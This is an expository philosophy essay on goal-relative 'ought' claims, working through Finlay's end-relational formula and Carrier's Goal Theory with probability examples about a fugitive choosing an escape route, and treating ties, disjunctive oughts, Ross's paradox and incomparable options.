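# What one ought to do to reach a goal when no single action is known to be best

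## Oughts that depend on a goal, and why they need a best action

A goal-relative ought is a claim that someone ought to do something, true because the act best furthers a stated or understood goal. An example is "To catch the early train, you ought to leave by six." Philosophers also call such claims hypothetical imperatives. The term comes from Immanuel Kant, who contrasted them with categorical imperatives, which apply to people whatever they want. Hardly anyone denies that some hypothetical imperatives are true. The view that all oughts, even moral ones, depend on a goal is more contested.

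Two recent theories take that view. Stephen Finlay (2009), in *What ought probably means, and why you can't detach it*, defends an end-relational theory, on which every "ought" is a claim about which option is most likely given that some end comes about. Richard Carrier (2025), in *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes*, argues that moral facts are the hypothetical imperatives that override all others, a position he elsewhere calls Goal Theory. On both theories, what a person ought to do depends on how the available actions rank relative to a goal. Both therefore give a clear answer when one action ranks highest and someone can identify it.

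### The parts of a goal-relative ought

Finlay's standard example, retold in Chrisman's review of Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues*, concerns a man called Max who wants to avoid the police. Someone says that, in order to evade arrest, Max ought to mingle with the crowd. If the building has a back door and slipping out through it is more likely to work, the remark is false. Mingling might work, and it might work better than most of Max's other options, but to evade arrest he ought to use the door. An act can therefore be a good means to a goal without being the one the agent ought to take.

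Whether such a remark is true depends on the goal, the options being compared, and a ranking of those options by how well each furthers the goal. Max's goal here is to evade arrest. If it were to face trial quickly, he ought to walk up to the nearest officer. If the landlord has bricked up the back door, Max can no longer leave that way, and the remark about the crowd may become true even though the crowd hasn't changed. The ranking also depends on what information is used. Someone who knows that an officer is standing in the alley will rank the door lower than Max does. Whose information counts is a separate dispute. Given the ranking, Max ought to take the highest-ranked option.

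Speakers usually leave some of this unsaid, and the grammar can mislead. In *Default Premise Semantics*, Cariani compares two pieces of advice for people who want to put sugar in their soup, that they should use a spoon and that they should get checked by a doctor. Using a spoon is a means to sugared soup, while the check-up is a response to somebody's wanting it, and nobody expects the check-up to help with the sugar. Only the advice about the spoon is a goal-relative ought with sugared soup as its goal.

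Linguists have not settled how the words of such sentences combine to give their meaning. Phillips-Brown (2019) argues in *Anankastic conditionals are still a mystery* that the well-known problem of conflicting goals still has no general solution. A person who wants to go to Harlem may also have goals that favour a different route, yet "if you want to go to Harlem, you have to take the A train" can still be true.

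### Finlay's formula

Finlay's theory takes its start from an "ought" that has nothing to do with conduct. Someone who says "It ought to rain tomorrow" means, roughly, that rain is more likely than the alternatives. Finlay proposes that "ought" has the same meaning in advice to Max, and that the difference lies in what the speaker takes as given. The adviser adds a supposition, namely that the end comes about. Let p stand for the act, q for the end coming about, and R for the set of relevant alternatives. Then p is what the agent ought to do, relative to that end, when

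pr(p | q) > pr(r | q), for all r in R.

In Max's case, this means that if he gets away, he is more likely to have used the back door than to have taken any other action available to him.

The formula looks backwards. Advice to Max should turn on how likely he is to escape if he uses the door, whereas the formula concerns how likely he is to have used the door if he escapes. That second probability also seems to depend on his habits, which should have no bearing on what he ought to do. Finlay meets both worries with an assumption that he calls "symmetry of choice". Before supposing that the end comes about, one treats every option as equally likely, whatever the agent's actual inclinations. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of a new fact, then does the rest:

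pr(option | escape) = pr(option) × pr(escape | option) ÷ pr(escape).

The first term on the right and the divisor are the same for every option, so the order of the results can depend only on how likely escape is under each option.

Suppose Max has three options. The back door gives him a 0.80 chance of escape, the crowd 0.60, and staying where he is 0.10. Each option starts with a probability of one third.

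| Option | Starting probability | Chance of escape with this option | Probability of this option and escape together | Probability of this option, given escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back door | 1/3 | 0.80 | 0.267 | 0.53 |
| Crowd | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| Staying put | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.07 |

The fourth column adds up to 0.50, the overall chance of escape, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Given a successful escape, the door is the most likely route to have been used because it is the most reliable.

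The formula would give the wrong result without equal starting probabilities. Suppose Max nearly always heads for a crowd, so that the starting probabilities are 0.90 for the crowd and 0.05 for each of the other options. Given that he escapes, the probability that he headed for the crowd is about 0.92, and for the door about 0.07. The formula would favour the crowd merely because Max likes crowds.

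Finlay also uses an example to show that people reason this way without training in probability. A schoolgirl, Jorja, can skip school only by feigning illness, which has a 0.9 chance of working, or by feigning tiredness, which has a 0.1 chance. An observer has no idea which she will try, but later learns that she managed to stay away. The observer would naturally conclude that she probably feigned illness.

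The formula uses a strict "greater than" sign, so at most one option can satisfy it, and none does if two tie for first place. Finlay also uses the comparison to distinguish what one ought to do, which is the likeliest of several ways to reach the end, from what one must do, which is the only way. He imagines a choice among three doors. One means certain death, another a 0.7 chance of death, and the last a 0.5 chance. A person who wants only to live ought to take the last door but does not have to, because the 0.7 door also offers a chance of survival. If the 0.7 door is removed, the person must take the 0.5 door, because it is then the only way to survive.

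An obvious objection is that the best means need not be the surest. People also care about cost, comfort and safety, and the surest way of evading arrest might kill Max. Finlay answers that anyone who rates a means lower for such reasons is judging it by further ends. Often the speaker had a fuller goal in mind from the start, such as evading arrest unharmed. The reply is fair, but it makes more depend on how the goal is described. Two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what Max ought to do, because they have different versions of his goal in mind. Finlay grants that ordinary talk involves several ends at once and that a complete theory would have to account for this.

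Chrisman raises a harder problem about things done for their own sake. If Max ought to live morally for its own sake, the end and the act are the same. The probability that he lives morally given that he lives morally is 1, so the claim is trivially true. The same reasoning makes it true that Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake, which most people would call false. Chrisman reconstructs a possible reply, that people who reject the claim about the grass disagree with it in preference and not in belief. That reply may or may not save the theory as an account of every "ought". The problem does not affect the theory's treatment of means, and the trouble over a best action is easiest to see when people choose among means.

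### Goal Theory

Carrier first asks which imperatives could be moral ones. He calls an imperative true if you ought to follow it. If another imperative overrides it, you ought to follow that one instead, so the first was not true. Moral facts must therefore be the imperatives that nothing overrides. Carrier adds that these must be hypothetical imperatives, because an agent has no reason to act on an imperative that serves none of its goals. He argues that every rational agent has goals, because being rational is itself a goal and brings others with it, such as finding out what is worth preferring. He concludes that there are moral facts for every rational agent in any possible universe.

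Carrier says the paper consolidates earlier work, chiefly a 2011 book chapter. Clarke's doctoral thesis defending Goal Theory, *Reconsidering the Nature of Moral Reality* (2019), quotes that chapter's recipe for deriving a particular ought. The recipe assumes that doing x will bring about A, that not doing x will bring about B, and that you will want A more than B when you are rational and sufficiently informed. If so, and if A comes about only through x and cannot come about alongside B, then you ought to do x.

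Clarke turns this into a definition, on which an act is morally right for a person if and only if it best serves what that person would most strongly desire, in the same circumstances, if fully rational and sufficiently informed. A fully rational person makes no errors of inference and has no cognitive biases. A sufficiently informed person knows enough of the relevant non-moral facts, for instance about their own desires and the consequences of acting, but need not be omniscient. Every alternative to the right act is wrong to some degree, which Clarke measures by how far its results fall short of those that the informed person would want most. Such a definition presupposes that the results of all the options lie on one scale.

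People's desires often conflict. In a 2011 post about the theory, Carrier ranks outcomes by how satisfying they would be to someone who reasoned validly from true beliefs, because he argues that satisfaction is the only thing anyone wants purely for its own sake. He accepts that this makes morality egoist in its foundations but denies that it makes morality selfish. His reason is that compassionate and honest people live more contentedly and gain more from cooperation, so the acts that best serve an informed person will mostly be decent. This claim rests on psychology and game theory, and it could be false for some people without undermining the definition.

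The definition depends on a step that Clarke defends at length, from what a person would do if rational and informed to what that person ought most to do. If the person would do x under those conditions, then telling the person to do something else means recommending an action the person would freely do only through ignorance or bad reasoning. Clarke finds it hard to see what could justify such an "ought". The argument is persuasive about wise conduct, but it extends to morality only if reason never permits anyone to override a moral requirement, a premise that the philosopher Bernard Gert rejected. Clarke replies that if reason did permit this, morality would have no bearing on how rational people act. A follower of Gert could still accept the whole derivation as an account of prudence without calling the resulting "ought" moral.

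Goal Theory and the end-relational theory both make an ought depend on what serves an end, and both involve comparing options. They differ over whose end it is. Chrisman explains that, for Finlay, an end is any state of affairs that someone might treat as an outcome, even if neither the agent nor a better-informed version of the agent would want it. "Max ought to turn himself in" can therefore be true relative to the end of doing what is morally right, even if no amount of information would make Max care about that. On Goal Theory, the same sentence is true only if a rational and informed Max would prefer the results of turning himself in to the results of fleeing.

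The theories also differ in subject. Finlay explains what the word "ought" means, in weather forecasts and chess as well as in ethics, and leaves open which ends are worth pursuing. Goal Theory explains what makes acts right. Clarke claims only that two descriptions with different meanings pick out one property, as "water" and "H2O" do. Carrier goes further and claims that the theory also gives the meaning of "ought" in practice.

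The theories therefore disagree about bad goals. On Finlay's theory, it is true that a guilty Max ought to use the back door, relative to the end of escaping. Carrier counts a practical imperative as true only if it accords with the overriding imperatives, so it is not true that Max ought to use the door if, once informed, he would rather stand trial.

### Why the goal stays optional

A goal-relative ought does not by itself give anyone a reason to take up the goal. This is easy to miss because the advice often takes the form of a conditional, and we can normally infer the second half of a conditional once we know the first half is true. Silk (2014), in *Why 'Ought' Detaches*, gives a harmless example. If your aim is to reach the Hancock Building, you ought to take Michigan Avenue; that is your aim; so you ought to take Michigan Avenue. His second example has the same form. If you want to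 torture innocent people as medieval torturers did, you ought to use thumbscrews. It seems monstrous to conclude that someone who does want this ought to use thumbscrews on innocent people. Philosophers call this the detaching problem because it comes from detaching the second half of the conditional and asserting it alone.

One popular solution is to read the "ought" as wide-scope, so that it applies to a whole conditional: if the person wants to torture, they use thumbscrews. The person can meet this requirement either by using thumbscrews or by giving up the goal, so it doesn't follow that they ought to use thumbscrews. Finlay objects that both ways of meeting the requirement count equally, and that the unwanted conclusion returns if the person cannot give up the intention or is justified in keeping it, because using thumbscrews is then the only way left to comply.

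Silk adds an objection from language. Suppose ten people in a hundred want to torture in the medieval way, and none of those ten uses thumbscrews. The other ninety do not want to torture, so most of the hundred comply with "either do not want this or use thumbscrews". Yet none of the would-be torturers is doing what "most people who want to torture ought to use thumbscrews" recommends, so the wide-scope reading has changed the meaning of the sentence. Silk concludes only that defenders of wide-scope requirements of rationality cannot support them by appeal to how such sentences sound, not that there are no such requirements.

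On Finlay's theory, the inference fails for a more general reason, since a probability is relative to what one supposes. The 0.53 for the back door is a probability given that Max escapes, and the fact that he wants to escape does not remove that condition. Mentioning what he wants only shows why the information might interest him. If he acts on the information, he is more likely to reach his end, but it "offers no guidance about whether to pursue the end".

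A drawback of this view is that it makes some appalling sentences true. A reviewer of Finlay's book in The Philosophers' Magazine observes that Saddam Hussein may have said something true if he told his planners in the 1980s that they ought to use chemical weapons on the Kurds. The sentence would be true as a statement about the means to his ends, and anyone may accept it as such while condemning both.

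Supporters of Goal Theory look for a goal that any rational and informed agent must have, so that the condition in the hypothetical imperative is always met and the ought applies without an "if". Ordinary goals remain optional. Wanting to torture does not mean that one ought to, because on Carrier's view an informed and rational person would want something else more.

### Goals that come in degrees

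Evading arrest is an all-or-nothing goal, and the chance of success is enough to rank the means to it. Many goals are not like that. A person can save more or less money, or relieve more or less suffering, and the likeliest way to achieve something may not be the way to achieve much. The usual measure for such cases is expected value, the average value of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

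EV(act) = Σ pr(outcome | act) × value(outcome).

Suppose Max's goal is to stay free for as many days as possible. The back door opens onto a street full of cameras, so if he escapes that way, the police will find him after 10 days. If he escapes through the crowd, he will have 20 days. If he stays put and the police overlook him, they will cross the building off their list and he will have 60. If each day of freedom counts as one unit of value and a failed escape as zero, the expected values are 0.80 × 10 = 8 for the door, 0.60 × 20 = 12 for the crowd, and 0.10 × 60 = 6 for staying put. Max now ought to mingle with the crowd, although the door still gives him the best chance of getting away. When a goal is all-or-nothing, success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so the expected value of each act equals its chance of success. Finlay's ranking is therefore a special case of ranking by expected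 value.

Calculating expected value requires numbers that measure how much better one outcome is than another, not just a ranking, because the calculation weighs a larger but less likely gain against a smaller but more likely one. Expected value is also hard to add to the end-relational theory. In *Weight for Stephen Finlay*, Evers (2013) tries to explain how much a reason weighs by using expected utility, the same kind of average taken over an agent's preferences. On the resulting theory, "A ought to X" does not logically entail that the balance of reasons favours A's doing X. The same is true of a simpler theory that Evers tries next.

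### When no single act comes out best

In the escape example, Max knows both chances, and 0.80 is well above 0.60. But the door and the crowd might instead each give him exactly a 0.80 chance, with no better option available. They would then be tied, and his goal would give him no reason to prefer one to the other.

Some options cannot be ranked. Suppose Max's goal is a good life after his escape, and the door leads to adventure abroad while the crowd leads to a quiet life near his family. Perhaps neither life is better than the other, and they are not equally good either. More precise odds of escape would not help him, because there is no common measure of the two lives.

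A ranking can also exist without Max being able to discover it. If the door offers a 0.80000 chance of success and the crowd 0.79999, the door is better, but no observation Max could make would reveal it. The hidden difference may also be large. Max's success might depend on whether an officer in the alley happens to look up as the door opens, which nobody can know beforehand. One of the two acts is then far better for Max's purpose, but he cannot find out which, however careful he is.

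## What one ought to do when two actions are equally good

Suppose Max can take only one of three options. The back door and the crowd each give him a 0.70 chance of evading arrest, and staying put gives him a 0.10 chance. Finlay's symmetry of choice requires each option to start with a probability of one third, and the calculation then proceeds as before.

| Option | Chance of escape with this option | Probability of this option and escape together | Probability of this option, given escape |
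|---|---|---|---|
| Back door | 0.70 | 0.233 | 0.47 |
| Crowd | 0.70 | 0.233 | 0.47 |
| Staying put | 0.10 | 0.033 | 0.07 |

Under Finlay's formula, Max ought to take an option only if it is more likely than every alternative. Neither using the door nor joining the crowd meets this condition, and staying put falls far short of it. So there is no option on his list that he ought to take, even though he knows his goal and every relevant probability.

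Given that Max escapes, the probability that he used the door or joined the crowd is 0.93, and the probability that he stayed put is 0.07. The theory therefore implies that he ought to use the door or join the crowd. This is a disjunctive ought, which requires a person to do one of several acts without requiring any particular one.

Finlay's *‘Ought’: Out of Order* keeps the strict "greater than" comparison, and ordinary usage supports it. Nobody would say that a fair coin ought to land heads. It ought to land heads or tails, because it will almost certainly not land on its edge. Similarly, if two subway lines reach Harlem equally well, someone who tells a visitor "you ought to take the A train" is mistaken, and anyone can correct them by mentioning the other line.

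Finlay describes the options being compared as mutually incompatible, so "door or crowd" cannot be on the same list as "door" and "crowd". One method is to keep the three original options and add the probabilities of "door" and "crowd" given escape, which gives 0.93. Another is to list only "door or crowd" and "stay put" and start each at one half, which gives the disjunction a probability of 0.875 given escape. Both methods lead to the same conclusion about Max's tie, but they can lead to different conclusions when the options in the disjunction are unequal.

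A disjunction can also be something one must do, not just something one ought to do. Finlay imagines Theseus rushing to save his compatriots from the minotaur and facing three doors, with chances of success of 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Theseus must choose one of the first two, since the third cannot work. Max only ought to do one or the other, because he has a one in ten chance of escaping if he stays where he is.

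### What holds in all the best possibilities

The standard account in linguistics gives the same verdict on simple ties without using probabilities. Gillies's *A problem about preference* states the general rule that someone ought to do a thing if they do it in all the best possibilities compatible with the relevant priorities and what we know. A possibility is a complete way things might go. When two acts tie for best, the person does one act in some of the best possibilities and the other act in the rest. The rule therefore does not require either act in particular, but it does require doing one or the other.

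Saint-Croix and Thomason, in *Chisholm’s Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, give the example of a card game in which Jones chooses one of three cards and wins $50 if it is a face card and nothing otherwise. If the cards, from left to right, are a jack, a 3 and a 9, he ought to choose the left card. If they are a queen, a king and a 4, it is not the case that he ought to choose the left card, because the middle one pays just as much, but he ought to choose either the left or the middle card.

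They derive this from a definition by the philosopher David Lewis. A person ought to do something if there is an outcome in which they do it and they also do it in every outcome at least as good. It is false that Jones ought to choose left, because taking the queen on the left wins him $50, but the outcome in which he takes the king is just as good, and in that one he does not choose left. The claim that he ought to choose left or middle is true because he does so in every outcome worth at least $50.

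Saint-Croix and Thomason also think that if the dealer told Jones, "there's no card you ought to choose", the only natural interpretation would be that there is no single face card on the table. Speakers can use a sentence that seems to deny any requirement to mean that no particular card is required. Someone who took it as permission to choose the 4 would have misunderstood.

Finlay and the standard account disagree when success is a matter of chance. Each card has a fixed payoff, but Max might escape by any of his three options. If we rank possibilities only by whether he escapes, one in which he stays put and the police overlook him is as good as any other in which he escapes. He therefore does not use the door or the crowd in all the best possibilities, so the simplest version of the standard account does not imply that he ought to use one or the other. Finlay criticises the account for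 judging an option by the best possibilities alone, since what happens in those may also happen in the worst. A defender can get the right answer by ranking each possibility by how promising Max's act was, whatever came of it. But the defender then has to rank the acts first, as on Finlay's theory.

A disjunctive ought has content only if it excludes some option. Gillies describes a person who wants to become mayor, which requires going to the pub, but who would also prefer not to go. These priorities compete, so the case differs from an exact tie, but the verdict has the same form. The person is not required to go and not required to stay away, but ought to do one or the other. Nobody could fail to do so, because going and staying away are the only possibilities, whereas Jones can fail to meet his requirement by choosing the 4.

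### Splitting one act into many

Ties become common once we describe acts in more detail, even if exact ties between quite different ways out of a building may seem rare. In the original case, the door was Max's single best option, with a 0.80 chance of escape, compared with 0.60 for the crowd and 0.10 for staying put. Now suppose that outside the door he can turn left or right, and that the choice makes no difference to his chances. If we list the two turns separately, he has four options, each with a starting probability of one quarter. Given that he escapes, the probabilities are 0.35 for going through the door and turning left, 0.35 for going through it and turning right, 0.26 for the crowd and 0.04 for staying put.

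It is now false that Max ought to go through the door and turn left, and false that he ought to go through it and turn right. The same is true of other details, such as which hand he pushes the door with and which foot he sets off on. Almost any act has several equally good versions, so almost every claim that someone ought to do an act specified in full detail is false. The standard account has the same consequence, since Max turns left in some of the best possibilities and right in others.

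This is less damaging than it looks, because the advice people actually give is less detailed. "Max ought to use the door" leaves the turn unspecified, so it amounts to a disjunctive ought about the more specific acts. It remains true on the standard account, because Max uses the door in all the best possibilities. Finlay's formula also gives the right result if we add the probabilities of the two versions, which total 0.70.

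But adding up causes trouble in other cases. Suppose we instead leave the door as a single option and split the crowd into two, so that Max can mingle near the fountain or near the bandstand, with a 0.60 chance of escape in either place. Each of the four options again starts at one quarter. Given that he escapes, the door has a probability of 0.38 and the two places in the crowd have a combined probability of 0.57. By the formula, Max should now join the crowd just because we described it as two options, even though the door is still safer.

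Weather forecasts do not have this problem. If the chance of a dry day is 0.4, of light rain 0.3 and of heavy rain 0.3, rain is more likely than not, even though "dry" is the most likely single entry. Those probabilities come from the weather, so dividing rain into two kinds does not change the total chance of rain. Max's starting probabilities come from a stipulation that he is equally likely to take each option on the list, so listing more places in the crowd gives the crowd a larger share of the probability. The stipulation must therefore apply to the options people are comparing. If "door", "crowd" and "stay put" start at one third each, the door comes out ahead however many places there are to stand in the crowd.

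Finlay's theory offers some support for this restriction, since Finlay doubts that people ordinarily think in terms of maximally detailed possibilities. People who know only that some miners are trapped in one of two shafts will naturally count two possibilities, not a vast number that differ in the position of every stone. The theory still needs an account of what determines the list. Boylan (2023), in *Putting oughts together*, holds that context supplies a background question, based on the distinctions speakers take to be relevant, and that "ought" concerns the best answers to that question. If the question is how Max should leave the building, "by the door" is an answer, and which way he turns afterwards does not matter.

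A coarse option set of this kind cannot remove every tie. It does not help when the door and the crowd are tied, because Max is asking which of those two to choose. A coarse set can also hide differences that matter. Suppose that turning left outside the door gives him a 0.95 chance of escape and turning right only 0.10, because an officer is standing on the right. Averaged over the two turns, the door gives him a 0.525 chance, which is worse than the crowd's 0.60. Advice based on the coarse set would send Max into the crowd, when he would do far better to use the door and turn left.

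A safer rule would merge only those versions of an act that further the goal equally well. The two turns would then count as one option in the original case but as two when the officer is there. If we apply the rule consistently, however, we must also merge the door and the crowd when each gives Max a 0.70 chance. The options are then "door or crowd" and "stay put", and "door or crowd" is the best one. Two tied acts and a single act that one can perform in two equally good ways therefore differ only in how we describe them.

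### Calling both tied acts "best"

Another proposal weakens the test by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in the formula, so that one ought to do an act if it is no worse than any other. Using the door and joining the crowd each have a probability of 0.47, so both pass. Max then ought to use the door and ought to join the crowd. Since he can do only one, he will fail to do something he ought to do even though he acts perfectly.

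The weaker test also gives poor results when doing both actions is possible but unwise. Boylan describes someone choosing a dessert from cannoli, cheesecake and apple pie. The pie and the cannoli are equally good and better than the cheesecake, but eating more than one dessert would make them ill. If they ought to have the pie and ought to have the cannoli, it seems to follow that they ought to have both, which is clearly false. Boylan concludes that each separate claim is false and that the strongest true claim is "I ought to have pie or cannoli". Boylan generalises this to every case with several incompatible best options.

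The argument uses a principle called agglomeration, which says that if someone ought to do each of two things and can do both, they ought to do both. Boylan defends it with a conversation about two painkillers that are unsafe together. Alice asks Billy whether she should take Advil or Aleve. If Billy tells her to take the Advil, he is committed to the view that she should not take the Aleve. If he has forgotten whether either works better for her, he can say he doesn't know if there is a particular one she should take, but if there is, she should not take the other. Both replies make sense if there can be at most one painkiller that she ought to take.

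Agglomeration has critics. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Attila and Genghis drive their chariots towards each other. They will avoid a collision if exactly one of them swerves, but neither does because both are too proud. Jackson holds that each ought to have swerved, but that it is false that both ought to have, since that would have caused a worse collision. Boylan replies that the example conflates what Attila ought to do, what Genghis ought to do, and what ought to happen. One of them ought to swerve and it does not matter which, so the question of what ought to happen is itself a tie with a disjunctive verdict. Finlay accepts that his theory does not guarantee agglomeration and suggests that this may be an advantage. He does not need the principle to deal with ties, since two rivals can never each be likelier than the other.

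The weaker test is still useful because it picks out the acts nobody could fault. Max would do nothing wrong by using the door or by joining the crowd, and English speakers would usually say that he may do either. On Finlay's theory, though, "may" and "could" have an even weaker meaning. Theseus could choose the 0.3 door, "albeit foolishly", because that choice leaves some chance of reaching his goal. In that sense Max could also stay put. A theory of ties therefore also needs the notion of an act with no better alternative. This is a stronger condition than having some chance of success, but a weaker one than being better than every alternative.

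### Ross's paradox

The disjunctive ought raises a well-known puzzle, which Alf Ross posed for commands in *Imperatives and Logic* (1941). If you post a letter, you have posted it or burned it, so the command to post it might seem to imply a command to post it or burn it. Yet you could obey the second command by burning the letter. The standard account of "ought" leads to the same puzzle. If you post the letter in all the best possibilities, you post it or burn it in all of them, so if you ought to post it, you ought to post it or burn it.

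This makes a disjunctive ought a poor way to report a tie. When Jones faces a queen, a king and a 4, he ought to choose left or middle. When he faces a jack, a 3 and a 9, he ought to choose left, so by the same reasoning he also ought to choose left or middle. The same sentence is true of both games, although the middle card pays $50 in the first and nothing in the second, so a player who acts on it may win nothing.

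Listeners nonetheless take "you ought to choose left or middle" to mean that either card will do. A common explanation is that they expect speakers to be cooperative. A dealer who knew that only the left card would win could have said so, which would have been shorter and more helpful, so mentioning both cards suggests that they are equally good. On this view, the disjunctive claim about the jack, the 3 and the 9 is true but misleading, just as it would be misleading to tell a hungry guest that there is food in the kitchen or the garage when all of it is in the kitchen.

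Some philosophers think the permission is part of the meaning, so that "you ought to do A or B" is true only if A and B are each acceptable. This blocks Ross's inference, because burning the letter is not acceptable. The sentence "Jones ought to choose left or middle, but I forget which" doesn't settle whether they are right. It seems to count against the proposal, since the speaker clearly isn't saying that either will do, but it may mean that either Jones ought to choose left or he ought to choose middle, and the speaker is unsure which. In a real tie both of those claims are false, although it is true that he ought to choose one or the other. The example does show how easily English speakers confuse a report of a tie with an admission of ignorance.

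Under Finlay's formula, whether Ross's inference goes through depends on how we assess a disjunction. In the original case, Max's chance of escape is 0.80 if he uses the door, 0.60 if he follows the crowd and 0.10 if he stays put. If we keep the three options separate and add up their probabilities, "door or stay put" gets 0.60 of the total and the crowd gets 0.40. Max then ought to use the door or stay put, and he could comply by staying put, his worst option. If we instead compare only two options, "door or stay put" and "crowd", the disjunction has an average chance of escape of 0.45, which is lower than the crowd's 0.60, so it is false that Max ought to use the door or stay put.

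Redrawing the list does not remove every such result. "Door or crowd" offers an average chance of 0.70, far above the 0.10 for staying put, so Max ought to use the door or join the crowd, even though the crowd is clearly the worse of the two. The average also assumes that he is equally likely to choose either one, but this makes no difference when the two tie. If the door and the crowd each offer a 0.70 chance, then "door or crowd" offers 0.70 however Max chooses between them. But "Max ought to use the door or join the crowd" does not imply that the options tie, so a full report of the tie has to add that each act is permissible.

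### Bentham and Moore on equally good acts

Moral philosophers who judge acts by their consequences have long used separate words for these claims. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham writes that an act that conforms to the principle of utility is one that ought to be done, or at least not one that ought not to be done. He also calls such an act right, or at least not wrong. The weaker claim in each pair fits a tie between two equally beneficial acts, because a person may do either, but neither is the one that the person ought to do.

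Bentham did not introduce the formula specifically to deal with ties. A few paragraphs earlier, he counts an act as conforming to the principle when it tends to increase the community's happiness more than to diminish it. Several rival acts can meet that condition, even if one does far more good than the others. If each of them ought to be done, people would constantly face requirements they could not jointly satisfy. Bentham therefore needs the weaker half of the formula for many unequal acts as well as for equal ones. He does not say in that passage when the stronger half applies to an act.

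In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore defines a person's duty as the action that will cause more good to exist than any possible alternative. This definition has the same structure as Finlay's formula, with amounts of good in place of probabilities. It likewise implies that when two actions tie for best, the person has no duty to do either one in particular.

Moore already allowed for ties in 1903. Immediately after defining duty, he says that a right or morally permissible act differs from a duty only in that it will not cause less good than any possible alternative. *Ethics* (1912) changes the emphasis by opening with a statement of utilitarianism that begins from right acts, defined as those to which the agent had no alternative that would have produced more pleasure. Moore then explains that an act can be right without being a duty, because several alternatives may produce equally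 good results.

Applied to Max's tie, with escape as the good to be achieved, Moore's two definitions and Finlay's "could" give these verdicts:

| Option | Moore's "duty": better than every rival | Moore's "right": no worse than any rival | Finlay's "could": some chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back door | No | Yes | Yes |
| Crowd | No | Yes | Yes |
| Staying put | No | No | Yes |
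| Door or crowd, as one option | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose there are finitely many options and every pair of them can be compared. Then an act is right if and only if it is no worse than any other, although the same test failed as an account of "ought". At least one act is always right. If exactly one is right, it is a duty. If several are right, none of them is a duty, but the agent has a duty to perform one of them.

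### Carrier's "no moral fact of the matter"

Goal Theory also ranks acts, so it too must account for ties. In the 2011 post, Carrier often writes as if one act were always best. He says that if someone is choosing among A, B and C, the most satisfying of the three is the morally correct one, and elsewhere he calls the most satisfying option "the only morally correct option". He also argues that there is always a reason to prefer one desire to another, since otherwise people would choose at random and no choice could ever be wrong.

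That last argument does not account for ties at the top of a ranking. If Max tosses a coin to decide between the door and the crowd, he chooses at random, but staying put would still be a mistake. Choosing at random among the best options does not stop choices from being right or wrong, which would happen only if all the options were equally good.

Carrier does consider a tie elsewhere in the same post, in reply to a critic who objected that Goal Theory would make everyone behave alike. He answers that people ought to be unique if that is more satisfying, and ought not to be if it is less satisfying. If it makes no difference, "there is no moral fact of the matter" whether they are unique or not. This could mean that people are not required to take one option rather than the other, or that they are not required to do anything at all. The two readings are equivalent here because everyone is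 either unique or not, so there is no third option for morality to forbid.

Suppose Max would find life after using the door exactly as satisfying as life after joining the crowd, and would find prison much less satisfying. There is no moral fact that he ought to prefer the door to the crowd. Under Goal Theory, however, he still ought not to let the police catch him, because that would serve his informed desires less well than either alternative. Clarke's measure of wrongness supports the same conclusion, since neither of the tied acts falls short of what the informed person would want most, while getting caught falls well short.

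Carrier's 2025 paper makes clear that he intends the weaker claim. *Objective Moral Facts Exist in All Possible Universes* allows for equally true moral imperatives, with no fact about which to prefer "so long as you prefer one of them". In the paper's example, nobody has a moral duty to become a firefighter in particular, but it may be a duty to take up some occupation that suits one's nature and circumstances. Refusing all work, or taking a job for which one is badly unsuited, would violate that duty, but someone who could do equally well as a firefighter or a nurse may become either.

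The position is defensible, but calling the tied imperatives "equally true" fits badly with the rest of the argument. If "use the door" and "join the crowd" are both true in Carrier's sense, Max ought to follow both, which he cannot do. Neither imperative supersedes the other, so on a strict reading of Carrier's definition, there would be no moral facts when two options are equally best. The paper's claim that there are always such facts for a rational agent would then be false.

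Carrier could avoid this by counting as moral any imperative that no other supersedes. Both tied imperatives would then qualify, but this would show only that obeying either is right in Moore's sense, not that Max ought to obey each of them. Alternatively, Carrier could treat "use the door or join the crowd" as the single imperative that supersedes the rest. This keeps the link between truth and what one ought to do, and it matches the career example, in which the duty is to take up some suitable occupation. This second repair is better, but it raises Ross's paradox, and Carrier would have to add that each of the tied acts is permissible.

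"No fact of the matter" is a misleading phrase for a tie. Philosophers often use it for indeterminate questions, which have no settled answer even when all the underlying facts are known. The questions about Max do have settled answers. The door and the crowd serve his goal equally well, so he ought to take one of them, but he may take either and has no duty to take the door in particular. His goal doesn't determine how he chooses between them. These answers would be less secure if the door and the crowd only looked equal because there was no way to rank them.

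## When actions cannot be ranked, or no fact settles which is best

When two options are tied or cannot be ranked, the person choosing may see no reason to prefer either. Philosophers distinguish the two cases with the small-improvement test, in which they imagine improving one option slightly. If the options were exactly tied, the improved one must now be better than the other, so if it isn't, they were not tied.

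Suppose Max wants both to escape and to keep his $10,000. The back door gives him a 0.70 chance of escape, but he can save only $2,000. The crowd gives him a 0.50 chance, and he can save $6,000. A friend will look after whatever he saves, so he keeps that amount even if the police catch him. If he stays put, he has a 0.10 chance of escape and the police seize everything. Staying put is clearly the worst plan, but Max may well find that neither of the other two plans is better than the other.

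Suppose he could save an extra $100 by the back door. The improved door is better than the original door. If the original door and the crowd were equally good, anything better than the original door, including the improved one, would also be better than the crowd. But the improved door doesn't seem better than the crowd, because someone torn between a better chance of freedom and $4,000 will still be torn when the difference is $3,900. So the original door and the crowd are not equally good, and if neither is better, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

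An exact tie is different because a small improvement breaks it. When the door and the crowd each gave Max a 0.70 chance and he cared only about escaping, raising the door's chance to 0.71 would have meant he ought to use the door. The improvement in the test also has to be small. If Max could save $5,900 by using the door, he would be giving up only $100 for a much better chance of freedom, and the door would clearly be better.

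The test relies on two judgements that are easy to confuse with weaker ones. Max's being unable to say that the improved door is better than the crowd does not make it true that the door is not better. Nicolas Espinoza's *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this point. If "better than" is vague, it may be indeterminate whether the door is better, and the test cannot distinguish this from the door's definitely not being better. The test does show that Max's choice differs from an ordinary, recognisable tie.

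### How several goals, or one vague goal, leave gaps

With a single all-or-nothing goal, any two options can be compared if each has one exact chance of success. The option with the higher chance is better, and options with equal chances tie.

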